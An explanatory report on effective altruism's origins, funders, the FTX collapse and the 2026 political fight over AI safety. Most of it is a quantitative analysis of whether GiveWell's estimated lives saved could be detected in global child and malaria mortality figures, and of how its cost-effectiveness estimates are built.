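# Effective altruism's record on health and welfare, and where its money has gone

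## Effective altruism, its main funders and the complaints about its record

Effective altruism is a movement and a set of organisations that try to find and fund whatever does the most good per unit of money or time. It developed in the late 2000s among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Its donors now pay for malaria nets, campaigns for farmed animals, pandemic preparedness and research on the safety of artificial intelligence. The largest donor gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In September 2026 the US government began attacking the movement by name, and an older argument about what its money has achieved reached a much wider public.

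### Origins

Most effective altruists trace their ideas to "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972, during a famine in Bangladesh. Levov (2026), in *Getting Good*, describes its central thought experiment, in which an adult walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. Wading in will muddy the adult's clothes, but almost everyone agrees that the adult ought to do it. Singer drew from this case the general principle that if we can prevent something very bad "without thereby sacrificing anything morally significant", we ought to do it. The principle applies regardless of distance, so for Singer a child dying of malaria on another continent has the same claim to our help as the child in the pond.

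Unlike the passer-by, who can see that wading in will save the child, a donor who posts a cheque has little idea whether it saves anyone. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, started GiveWell to find out which charities could show results. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can in 2009, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named after the length of a working life, started in 2011. The movement still had no name. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) reports that MacAskill complained to colleagues that October that the usual term was "do-gooder", "and it sucks", and that they then brainstormed with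 words like "effective", "rational" and "altruism".

*The sad decline of effective altruism*, an essay by an early follower, summarizes the movement's original pitch as two ideas: people who live comfortably in rich countries have a duty to give money to the world's poorest, and the best charities are so much more cost-effective than the worst that choosing a good one matters as much as giving at all. Neither idea involves AI or future generations.

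### Causes and funders

The money now goes to four main causes. The first is global health and development, which aims to reduce illness, early death and poverty in poor countries through programs such as bed nets, seasonal malaria medicine, vitamin A and payments to families who vaccinate their babies. The second is farm animal welfare, which the movement has included from the start because its founders counted animal suffering too. The third, which funders call global catastrophic risk, covers threats that could kill or disempower much of humanity, mainly advanced AI and engineered pandemics. The fourth is the movement itself, including conferences, student groups, fellowships and career advice. Funders justify this spending by the work and donations they expect from the people they recruit.

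Effective altruists choose between causes by looking for problems that are "important, neglected, and tractable". In a defence of effective altruism titled *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a former US diplomat, frames this test as asking how many people a project helps, whether anyone else is already working on it, whether it would happen anyway, and whether it works when somebody checks.

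Much of the spending on catastrophic risk rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The reasoning is arithmetic. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives, and a grant cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. Multiplied out, the grant is worth a million lives, far more than the same money could buy in nets. Everything depends on the one in a million, which nobody can measure. (Plenty of people worry about AI without being longtermists, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive today.)

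Three organisations recur in any account of the money.

- **GiveWell** researches charities, mostly in global health, and directs donors' money to the ones it rates best. It doesn't hand out the nets. Charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation do that.
- **Coefficient Giving**, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants in all four causes. It began as a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna. Good Ventures is still its main donor.
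- **The Survival and Flourishing Fund** is much smaller. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, one of the founding engineers of Skype, and most of it goes to reducing the risk of human extinction, AI above all.

Adding these organisations' totals together can count the same dollar twice, because Coefficient Giving has paid for many grants that GiveWell recommended. The movement also has no agreed boundary, and many people who share its aims dropped the label after its scandals, so estimates of "effective altruist money" depend a good deal on whom they include.

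### Terms used in the argument

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which people or villages get a programme, then compare them with those that did not. Because the two groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference too large to be chance must come from the programme. The movement did not invent this method, which Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee brought into anti-poverty work years earlier, winning the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for it. Scharpf (2026), who trained as a development economist and worked on such trials, pointed this out with some irritation in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*.

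A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so it measures both on one scale. In the simplest version, a child who dies at 5 and could have expected to reach 75 loses 70 DALYs. A year of illness counts as a fraction of a DALY, depending on severity, so ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 count as 2. Preventing that death therefore scores 35 times as much as curing that condition, but this comparison depends on the weights, which people may dispute.

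Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. If a donor buys 100,000 nets for a district and the government cancels an order for 40,000, the donor has added 60,000 nets. Evaluators have to infer how many nets the government would have bought, because they can't observe the same district without the donor.

A cost-effectiveness estimate is a calculation of the good expected per dollar. The most quoted kind is the cost per life saved, which is a programme's cost divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reports GiveWell's calculation that it had directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 and that this would save over 36,000 lives, at about $5,200 each. The 36,000 figure is a statistical expectation, so the individual people saved cannot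 be identified.

### FTX and the quarrel of 2026

Among the careers the movement recommended was "earning to give", taking a highly paid job in order to donate the pay. Sam Bankman-Fried became its best-known practitioner. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, a hostile account by a former sympathiser, Torres (2026) writes that MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012 and became a moral adviser to him. Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By June 2022 his FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments, largely on longtermist themes, and he was talking of giving away up to $1 billion that year.

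FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had been using customers' deposits in a fraud of about $8 billion, and in 2024 a US judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The movement lost one of its largest funders and much of its good reputation. The collapse also showed that totals of committed money can be misleading. 80,000 Hours had estimated that donors committed $46 billion to the movement's causes between 2015 and 2021, but part of that was Bankman-Fried's paper wealth.

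The quarrel of 2026 was about AI from the beginning and had little to do with charity. Earlier in the year the AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sneered at "defective altruism". In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace their work. Technology shares fell, and President Trump declared AI risk a hoax. Futrelle (2026) writes in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, then posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism".

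Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology "that is pretty dystopian", and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort aimed at Amodei personally. Accounts differ on how far Anthropic belongs to the movement. Torres calls it "basically an EA organization". Scribner notes that its early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, but that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

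In October *The Economist* put the movement on its cover as the century's biggest idea, in an issue that also carried a long report and a response from MacAskill. On 20 October Singer (2026) published his own reply to the Department of War, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*. He contrasted the $1.4 billion that donors had directed through GiveWell with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he blamed for a great many preventable deaths. Trump's attack on the movement did not bring the left to its defence. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's rich had embraced the movement as an excuse for hoarding wealth.

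Much more money may now depend on whether effective altruism's existing record deserves imitation. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes. *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) cites an estimate that up to $156 billion could flow from the company into philanthropy. A tenth of that would be about eleven times the $1.4 billion in Singer's reply.

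### Three complaints about the record

A fair amount of the autumn's polemic had nothing to do with results. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, objected that effective altruists give no precedence to their own country or even their own species. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) makes a similar case about the family: a parent rightly loves a daughter more than a stranger, and the movement treats that preference as a defect. People who hold these views would hold them even if every net had saved a life. The complaints about the record come down to three claims:

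1. Global figures for health and happiness show no visible change that anyone can credit to the movement.
2. The money has moved to think tanks, AI safety and the movement itself.
3. The cost-effectiveness figures are not credible.

Critics rarely use statistics to make the complaint about global figures. It follows more from the left's long-standing argument that poverty and disease result from political and economic arrangements that a shipment of nets doesn't change. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made a version of that argument in a 2015 review of MacAskill's first book. Another philosopher, Crary (2021), noted in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that left-wing activists had complained about the movement's depoliticising tendencies but had mostly excused it. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, an insider critique, adds that the movement has lost years on dead-end ideas. Defenders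 reply that the sums are too small to show up in worldwide totals, and they point to GiveWell's estimate of about 340,000 lives saved.

The most widely supported claim is that the money has moved, and its supporters otherwise agree on little. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis counted more than half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants as going to long-term and existential risk, and described the resulting conferences, think tanks and fellowships as a way to spread money around a self-selecting community. On the right, Sankar and Sacks describe much the same network as a political machine for controlling AI. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk and by some definitions a longtermist, told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders select, knowingly or not, for the ideas they already like. Olvera replies that AI safety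 now has its own recruits and is becoming a separate movement, and defenders also cite record global health grants in 2025 and 2026. Olvera's reply is a fair description of the people, but it does less to answer Davis's complaint, which is about where one funder sent its money.

Academics and practitioners make the complaint about credibility most forcefully. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objects to the assumption that anyone can gather the data and calculate the single best thing to do. Others dispute particular inputs, especially the contested research behind mass deworming, which GiveWell continued to fund. Scharpf writes that "spreadsheet confidence cannot replace hard evidence", but she also says that the movement's early evaluators relied on the Nobel winners' trials, so she is partly disputing who deserves the credit. Critics on the right mostly ignore the numbers. Inside the movement,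 MacAskill has called the calculations "our best guesses", and GiveWell keeps a public page of its mistakes. The defence is that the calculations are estimates based on trials, and that the people who make them correct them publicly. This defence is much stronger for malaria nets than for AI safety, where no trial can supply the inputs.

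## How large an effect would have to be to show in global health figures

Deaths of children under five fell from about 6.1 million in 2015 to 4.9 million in 2024, though the fall has slowed. GiveWell's donors paid for a great many malaria nets over those years, but the fall doesn't show that the nets contributed to it, and the slowdown doesn't show that they achieved little. Both inferences conflate three claims that need different evidence.

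The weakest claim is that a health indicator changed, which takes only two reliable measurements to show. To show that effective altruism contributed to the change, its defenders need evidence that the bed nets reached villages, that people slept under them, and that sleeping under a net prevents deaths. A real contribution can still be far too small to see in a worldwide total. Showing that effective altruism caused a measurable share of the change is much harder, because it requires an estimate of what the total would have been without the money, precise enough for the difference to stand out from the error. Critics who find no trace of effective altruism in world health figures are looking for a measurable share, while defenders who cite nets and trials are usually arguing for a contribution.

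### The arithmetic for child deaths

According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), the programmes that GiveWell funded in 2025 should save about 86,000 lives. That is about 2% of the roughly 4.33 million under-five deaths in low-income and lower-middle-income countries in 2024. The real yearly share is probably lower, because some grants run for several years and GiveWell counts the whole sum in the year it commits the money. However, the 86,000 leaves out any lives saved by grants whose main purposes do not include reducing deaths, and counting those would raise the share.

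The UN's regular report *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 7.08 million children under five died worldwide in 2010, 6.10 million in 2015 and 4.86 million in 2024 (range 4.7 to 5.2 million). If annual deaths fell in a straight line between those years, about 88 million young children died from 2010 to 2024. GiveWell's cumulative estimate of 340,000 lives saved is about 0.4% of that, or one death prevented for every 260 that happened.

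| Quantity | Deaths or lives |
|---|---|
| Under-five deaths worldwide, 2024 | 4,860,000 |
| Width of the UN's range for 2024 | about 500,000 |
| All lives GiveWell estimates it has saved | about 340,000 |
| Average yearly fall in under-five deaths, 2015–2024 | about 138,000 |
| Lives GiveWell expects its 2025 grants to save | about 86,000 |

Everything GiveWell thinks it has achieved since it began would fit inside the UN's uncertainty about a single year.

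That comparison is a little unfair, since an error that makes the 2015 estimate too high probably makes the 2024 estimate too high as well. The change between the two years can therefore be more certain than either total, but its range is also wide. Sharrow and colleagues estimate that the under-five death rate has fallen by 1.5% a year since 2015, with a range of 0.8% to 1.9%. If GiveWell's grants had gone from saving nobody in 2015 to saving 86,000 children a year in 2024, which exaggerates the growth, they would have sped up the fall by about 0.2 percentage points a year, less than a fifth of the width of that range.

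The long-run trend also doesn't support crediting the movement with the fall in deaths. The death rate fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015, when effective altruism was tiny or did not exist, and much more slowly afterwards. The slowdown is not evidence that effective altruism harmed children, because much larger forces drive the trend. Half of the fall in yearly deaths since 2000 happened in Southern Asia, where the number dropped from 3.8 million to 1.2 million. In sub-Saharan Africa, which has nearly all the world's malaria, yearly deaths have fallen by only 7% since 2015, partly because more children are born there each year.

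Child deaths are also measured least well where they are most common. The 20 countries with the highest under-five death rates had 44% of the world's under-five deaths in 2024 but supply only 11% of the data points behind the estimates. The UN group re-estimates the whole series in each round, so the difference between a number published in 2020 and one published in 2026 reflects changes in data and method as well as changes in mortality.

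To match the width of the UN's range for one year's total, the movement would have to prevent around 500,000 child deaths annually, nearly six times what GiveWell expects from its 2025 grants. GiveWell directed $427 million that year. At the same cost per life, saving 500,000 lives would take about $2.5 billion a year.

The true price is probably higher, because GiveWell tries to fund the best opportunities first. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell has lowered its bar for grants from 8 to 6 times its cash benchmark, a unit based on the value it assigns to giving money directly to very poor people. GiveWell expects its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion. At the 2025 rate of lives saved per dollar, $1 billion would save about 200,000 lives, equal to 4% of the world's under-five deaths, which is still well inside the range.

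Saving even half a million lives a year would only make the effect large enough to notice. The total number of deaths was already falling by an average of 138,000 a year, mostly for other reasons, and researchers would still have to estimate how far it would have fallen anyway.

### Malaria is the hard case

Any effect of the movement's money should be easiest to see in malaria deaths, because nets and preventive medicine are its best-known purchases and deaths from one disease make a much smaller total than all child deaths. According to WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025), estimated malaria deaths fell from 864,000 in 2000 to 578,000 in 2015, then rose to 610,000 in 2024. The 2026 edition came out on 9 December, and WHO's summary of it, carried by allAfrica (2026), puts deaths in 2025 at 634,000, including 464,000 among children under five. WHO's strategy had called for cuts of at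 least 75% in case and death rates between 2015 and 2025, and the world missed both milestones.

Whether malaria has got worse since 2015 depends partly on the indicator. According to the 2025 edition, deaths rose by 5.5% between 2015 and 2024, but the population at risk grew faster, so the death rate fell from 14.9 to 13.8 per 100,000 people at risk. Cases per 1,000 people at risk rose from 59 to 64, so critics who say progress against malaria has stalled are right.

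Yearly changes in estimated malaria deaths are small compared with revisions to the estimates. According to ABC News' *Malaria cases and deaths rose in 2025 as funding gaps persisted* (2026), malaria killed about 6,000 more people in 2025 than in 2024, which implies that WHO now puts the 2024 figure at about 628,000. Its estimate a year earlier was 610,000, so the revision of about 18,000 deaths is three times the reported increase.

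These numbers vary because nobody counts most of the deaths. For the African countries with moderate to high transmission, WHO estimates how many children under five died from all causes, then estimates the share that malaria caused. Errors in both estimates affect the result, and the range for 2024 is 561,000 to 738,000 deaths. The 86,000 lives that GiveWell expects to save are not all malaria deaths in one year, but even if they were, they would equal less than half the width of that range. The effect of a far larger funder, the American government's President's Malaria Initiative, would also be smaller than that width. In slides on its *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025), WHO cites modelling that put the deaths averted by the programme at 107,000 in a year.

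The best-known estimate of how much malaria nets have prevented across Africa also comes from a model, which Samir Bhatt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015. They matched thousands of surveys in which health workers had tested people for the malaria parasite to reconstructions of how many people in each place and year had nets, indoor spraying or effective drugs. They then estimated how infection varied with coverage, allowing for climate and other local conditions, and how much malaria there would have been with no coverage. Compared with that scenario, they estimated that the three measures averted 663 million cases of illness between 2000 and 2015, with a range of 542 to 753 million. Nets accounted for 68% of these, or about 450 million cases.

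The model's weak point is its comparison with an Africa without nets, which nobody observed. If the districts that received many nets also got better clinics or housing in the same years, some of the benefit that Bhatt and colleagues attributed to nets may have come from those improvements. WHO gives a similar caveat about its own estimate that 14 million malaria deaths were averted between 2000 and 2024, saying that rising living standards and urbanisation probably helped. Randomised trials of nets make it hard to believe that the true effect is near zero, but they cannot confirm a figure like 450 million.

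### Who paid for the nets

Effective altruists can take credit for very little of what nets achieved before 2015. GiveWell did not rank the Against Malaria Foundation as its top charity until 2011, and the sums were small for some years afterward. The main buyers were the President's Malaria Initiative and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools money from governments and private donors. Countries have received more than 3 billion treated nets. From 2010 to 2024, international sources covered 67% of the world's malaria spending, and the governments of affected countries covered the rest.

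The movement's share is larger today, though still small. In 2025, about 39% of the money that GiveWell directed, or roughly $167 million, went to preventing and treating malaria. That equalled just under 5% of the $3.55 billion that malaria programmes had worldwide that year. The $55 million for the Against Malaria Foundation equalled about 1.6%. Some of these grants will pay for work in later years, so the share of 2025's actual spending was probably lower.

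Changes in other donors' funding can easily outweigh sums of this size. *Malaria Progress Stalls As Mosquitoes Evolve And Funding Falls* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that malaria funding fell from $3.98 billion in 2024 to $3.55 billion in 2025, after the United States and other Western countries cut their aid. That drop of about $430 million was slightly more than GiveWell directed to all causes that year. The American contribution alone fell by $250 million. Mosquitoes are also becoming resistant to the usual insecticide, and the malaria parasite to the main drug. Malaria deaths could therefore have risen in 2025 even if every net that GiveWell's donors bought had worked as hoped.

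A charity's share of the spending can also differ from its share of the effect. A charity that buys one net in fifty for a national campaign prevents no additional malaria if the Global Fund would have bought those nets anyway. If the nets went to a district that every other funder had abandoned, the charity may add well over a fiftieth of the campaign's benefit.

Counterfactual claims need not add up to 100%. Two funders may each be right that a campaign would have collapsed without its support, and if both count all the lives the campaign saved, they count everyone twice. GiveWell describes the roughly 16 million nets it funded in 2025 as "additional", which is a judgement about what other funders would have done and can't be checked against global malaria figures.

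### Whether a country or a district could show an effect

An effect is easier to detect in a smaller area. In a district with 20,000 births a year and the average under-five death rate for sub-Saharan Africa, 71.6 per 1,000 births, about 1,430 young children would die each year, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about 40. A programme that cut child deaths by 13% would prevent about 190 of them, which would be noticeable in a complete register of deaths.

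Few poor districts have a complete register, so researchers often rely on household surveys that ask mothers about the children they have had. A survey covering 500 births in this district would find about 36 deaths without the programme and 31 with it. Either number would typically vary by about 6 through chance alone, so the survey could not reliably detect the effect, even though it would be real and large by the standards of public health.

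Researchers measured the 13% used in this example. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began giving children the RTS,S malaria vaccine in selected areas in 2019, which left other areas for comparison. Among children of the right age for the vaccine, deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13%. A malaria programme can therefore have a measurable effect on overall child mortality, but measuring this one took several years, three countries and an evaluation that its organisers had planned before the first dose.

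Without a comparison group, even a large change in one country is hard to interpret. Madagascar handed out nets in 2021, and by 2024 they were past their useful life. The replacement campaign did not come until late that year. Malaria deaths rose by 31%, or about 4,900 people, between 2023 and 2024, but the rise can't be attributed to the aging nets alone, because extreme weather had also created new breeding sites for mosquitoes and cut people off from clinics. In the same year, Zimbabwe's estimated malaria deaths fell by 77%. National malaria figures swing so much from year to year that a donor's nets could appear to have succeeded or failed depending on the year they were funded.

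Aleksandra Jakubowski and colleagues (2017), in *The US President's Malaria Initiative and under-5 child mortality in sub-Saharan Africa*, compared 19 countries that received the initiative's money with 13 that did not, before and after it began. The programme was associated with a 16% lower yearly risk of death among young children. The US government did not choose the countries at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Still, the study shows that a large funder working in a limited set of countries can have a detectable effect on all-cause mortality.

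No comparable study of the money that GiveWell directs seems to exist, and one would be difficult to do. GiveWell funded programmes in 32 countries in 2025, often to fill gaps in campaigns that other funders were mostly paying for, so there is no clean set of "GiveWell districts" to compare with the rest. Routine checks don't measure deaths. In Uganda, for instance, surveyors visit homes to check whether families still have and use their nets, and what condition the nets are in. A funder could learn more by randomising the order in which districts receive nets and recording child deaths in all of them. Some districts would then have to wait for something that GiveWell already believes saves lives, although campaigns rarely reach every district at once.

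The lack of a visible effect in global figures is therefore weak evidence against the movement. A funder whose best year might prevent 2% of child deaths in poorer countries should expect the worldwide curve to look the same whether its grants succeed or fail. For the flat malaria numbers that critics cite to fall, a small donor would have to outweigh population growth, drug resistance and the US aid budget. Defenders can't use the global figures either, because the long fall in child mortality is mostly due to governments, parents, economic growth and much larger aid programmes. It doesn't support the figure of 340,000, which depends on trials that measured deaths in a limited number of places and on models that extend the results to everywhere else.

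## How an estimate of lives saved is built

GiveWell calculates lives saved from rates. Its researchers ask how many children in an area would die of malaria in a year without nets, how much of that risk a net removes, how many of the children would have had a net anyway, and what it costs to reach one of them. For any life-saving programme, the calculation has roughly this form:

deaths averted per dollar = (m × t × e × a × r × s) ÷ c

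- m: the baseline death rate, meaning the share of unprotected people who would die from the disease in a year
- t: the number of years for which the programme protects someone
- e: the effect found in trials, as a fraction of those deaths
- a: an adjustment for weak evidence and for a setting unlike that of the trials
- r: the share of recipients who would otherwise have gone without
- s: the share of the benefit that remains after allowing for displacement of other funders
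- c: the cost of reaching one person

GiveWell multiplies the inputs together, so an error in one changes the estimate by the same proportion. If malaria kills half as many children in an area as GiveWell thinks, saving a life there costs twice as much as it estimated.

### A million dollars of nets in Nigeria

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, the published reasoning for a $96 million grant made in December 2024, starts its calculation for Nigeria with an arbitrary $1 million.

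| Step | Input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five | $20.20 | about 49,500 children |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | about 38,500 additional children |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | about 46,000 child-years |
| Yearly malaria death rate | 0.68% | about 315 deaths without nets |
| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | about 170 deaths averted |
| Cost per under-five death averted | | about $5,875 |

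Without nets, about seven in every 1,000 of these children would die from malaria in a year, and nets would prevent about four of those deaths. Most of the money therefore goes to protecting children who would have survived anyway. This is unavoidable because nobody knows in advance which children malaria will kill.

GiveWell's final figure of about $4,300 per life saved covers people of all ages. Counting only children under five, the cost is about $6,900 per life, after GiveWell deducts 15% from the deaths averted because other funders might have paid for some of the nets. The all-ages figure is lower because nets also protect older people. Over the whole grant, GiveWell expects to avert about 17,000 deaths among children under five and 10,000 among older children and adults. At that ratio, the $1 million for Nigeria would avert about 100 deaths among older people in addition to 170 among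 young children. The 15% deduction reduces that total of 270 to about 230, which works out at about $4,350 per death averted, close to GiveWell's figure.

The newest estimate for malaria nets is similar. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets across the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant should avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each.

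### Where the inputs come from

The cost per child is the part of the estimate closest to simple accounting. In the Ugandan example in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), a delivered net cost $4.25, people used 63% of the nets, 1.8 people slept under each one, and 17% of the population was under five. Dividing $4.25 by the product of the last three figures gives about $22 per young child. Even here, GiveWell called the 63% a rough estimate and applied it to every country, though it doubted that usage was the same everywhere.

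The death rate is much less certain, because most deaths in these places are never officially registered. For DRC, GiveWell averaged three estimates of the share of children who die before their fifth birthday: 6.8% from the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international modelling project, 9.0% from the UN, and 9.3% from a household survey. The average is 8.4%. GiveWell attributes 35.5% of those deaths directly to malaria. It then adds 0.569 deaths for each of these, because malaria programmes often reduce mortality by more than the malaria figures alone would predict. This raises malaria's share to 56%. On these figures, malaria kills about 4.7% of children before their fifth birthday, or a little under 1% a year. GiveWell uses 0.88%.

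GiveWell thinks the 56% could plausibly be off by 30% in either direction. It has also lowered its allowance for indirect deaths from 0.75 per malaria death in the 2023 model to 0.569. That change alone cuts the estimated malaria deaths by about a tenth.

The effect of nets has the best evidence. GiveWell starts from a review that pooled randomised trials and found that distributing nets reduced malaria cases by 45%. It applies this effect to deaths as well. It then deducts between 4% and 33%, depending on the place and type of net, for insecticide resistance that has spread since the trials. It also adjusts upward because some people in the trial communities did not use their nets, and GiveWell wants to estimate the effect on a child who does. The result was 51% for Uganda and is 55% in the Nigerian calculation.

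For years GiveWell more or less guessed what share of people would have had a mosquito net anyway. In 2023 it assumed 5% to 10% and said it had not tried to estimate the share empirically. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025), GiveWell's follow-up to an internal search for errors, lists as a mistake its failure to account for people who get a programme from other sources. GiveWell's later estimates are 22% in Nigeria and 25% in DRC. Raising the share from the middle of the old range to 22% cuts the estimated benefit by about a sixth.

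Displacement of other funders is the hardest input to check, and GiveWell estimates it largely by asking people. Before the December 2024 grant, its staff talked to national malaria programmes, the Global Fund and the President's Malaria Initiative about what would happen without the money. In 2023 GiveWell put the chance that others would replace its funding for mosquito nets at 20% to 60%. It deducted only 15% to 40% of the benefit, because a displaced funder can spend its money on something else useful.

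In DRC the issue is much larger than a 15% deduction suggests. The grant will pay for up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only 46 million additional ones. GiveWell expects that the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets without the grant, and will now spend a similar sum on delivery alone. These expectations are based on discussions, and the Global Fund has not committed to them. If it moves some of the $115 million to another country, the grant will add fewer than 46 million nets.

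GiveWell publishes a range for most inputs. The range for the Nigerian death rate is 0.34% to 1.02%, and varying that input alone across its range would move the programme's overall score from 7 to 22 times the cash benchmark. GiveWell's staff set the ranges by subjective judgement to run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so they expect the true value to fall outside the range about half the time.

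### Hundreds of nets for one life

GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) gives average costs for the four programmes it rates as top charities, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. Dividing the cost per life by the cost per unit shows how many nets or doses it takes to save one life. The last two columns extend this to everything GiveWell's donors have paid for in these programmes since 2009.

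| Programme | Cost per unit | Cost per life saved | Units per life | Units funded, 2009–2024 | Lives implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $6 per net delivered | $5,500 | about 900 | 101.2 million | about 110,000 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child treated | $4,000 | about 570 | 76.1 million | about 133,000 |
| Vaccination incentives | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 | about 31 | 1.0 million | about 32,000 |
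| Vitamin A | $2 per child supplied | $3,500 | about 1,750 | 142.2 million | about 81,000 |

The charity Nothing But Nets once told donors that $100 spent on $10 nets would save ten lives, or one life per net. GiveWell (2017) used this claim to show how misleading low prices can be. If saving one life takes about 900 nets, the claim overstated the lives saved by a factor of about 900.

The table's rows use different units. The vaccination programme pays families whether or not they would have come to the clinic anyway, and the $146 is that whole cost divided by the number of infants who would otherwise have missed their vaccines. The other three rows count everybody who gets the net, medicine or supplement. The table therefore doesn't show that vaccinating an infant is thirty times as effective as hanging a net. The ratios are also imprecise, because GiveWell rounds the cost per life up to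 the next $500 and the unit cost to the nearest dollar. The vitamin A ratio could be anything from about 1,200 to 2,300.

Averages also hide large differences between places. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants for malaria medicine. In Borno, Nigeria, it cost $6 to treat a child and about $3,500 to save a life. In Togo the figures were $12 and $6,500. Since GiveWell tries to fill the most cost-effective funding gaps first, an extra donation usually goes somewhere less cost-effective than average. In GiveWell's hypothetical example, the first $1 million of nets saves 200 lives and the next $2 million, spent in areas with less malaria, saves 250. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but the cost for the next $2 million is $8,000 per life.

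The estimated cost of saving a life can change a lot even when the price of the product hardly changes. In GiveWell's averages for 2022, vitamin A supplements cost $2 per child and $5,000 per life saved. In its averages for 2022–2024, they still cost $2 per child, but $3,500 per life saved. The difference must come mostly from where the money went or from the other inputs to the estimate.

### The cash benchmark

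GiveWell converts every benefit into "units of value" because cost per life saved can't be used to compare nets with a programme that raises incomes or treats a disability. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year, starting from $2.15 a day, which was the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell set the benchmark. GiveWell estimates that cash given to people this poor produces about 0.003 units per dollar, so one unit costs about $330. This rate is the cash benchmark, and a programme that scores 10 produces ten times as many units for the same money.

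In the Nigerian calculation, each of the 170 deaths averted among young children counts for 116 units. That makes about 19,700 units for $1 million, which GiveWell scores at 6 times the benchmark. Averting these deaths accounts for half of the benefits in the model. Another 20% comes from deaths averted among older people, and the remaining 30% from extra income that children will earn as adults because they had less malaria. Including these other benefits doubles the score to 12. GiveWell then adds 53% for further benefits and drawbacks, deducts 4% for factors specific to the charity, and deducts the 15% for displacement, which brings the score to about 15.

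The income part makes up 30% of the total, but GiveWell doubts the quality of the evidence behind it. The estimate comes from two studies of historical malaria eradication campaigns, and GiveWell cuts their combined result by 70% because of that doubt. GiveWell has said it is nervous about how much of the total depends on this part. The cost per life saved is unaffected because it leaves income out.

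Until November 2025, GiveWell expressed scores as multiples of "cash". It based this benchmark on the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to very poor households. A year earlier, GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* had raised the estimate for that programme to 3 to 4 times its previous level. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) attributes the increase mainly to new evidence of benefits to neighbours, among whom recipients spend the money, and of improvements in health.

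GiveWell kept the benchmark at its old value after the re-rating, but separated it from GiveDirectly and now defines it by the gain in recipients' consumption alone. Old and new scores therefore remain comparable, but "16 times the benchmark" no longer means 16 times as good as giving cash. By GiveWell's current estimates, the DRC grant is about 4 to 5 times as good as GiveDirectly's programme. In December 2024, a month after the re-rating, GiveWell still described a net grant as 14 times "unconditional cash transfers". Taken literally, that phrase overstates the advantage of nets by a factor of three or four.

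The funding threshold, or bar, is the score a programme normally needs before GiveWell will fund it. GiveWell sets the bar at the level where it expects to have enough money to fund every programme above it, so the bar falls when donors give more. In 2026 GiveWell lowered it from 8 to 6. It estimates that the change may allow about $90 million in grants that year that it might not otherwise have made. It also says most of its programmes score well above the bar.

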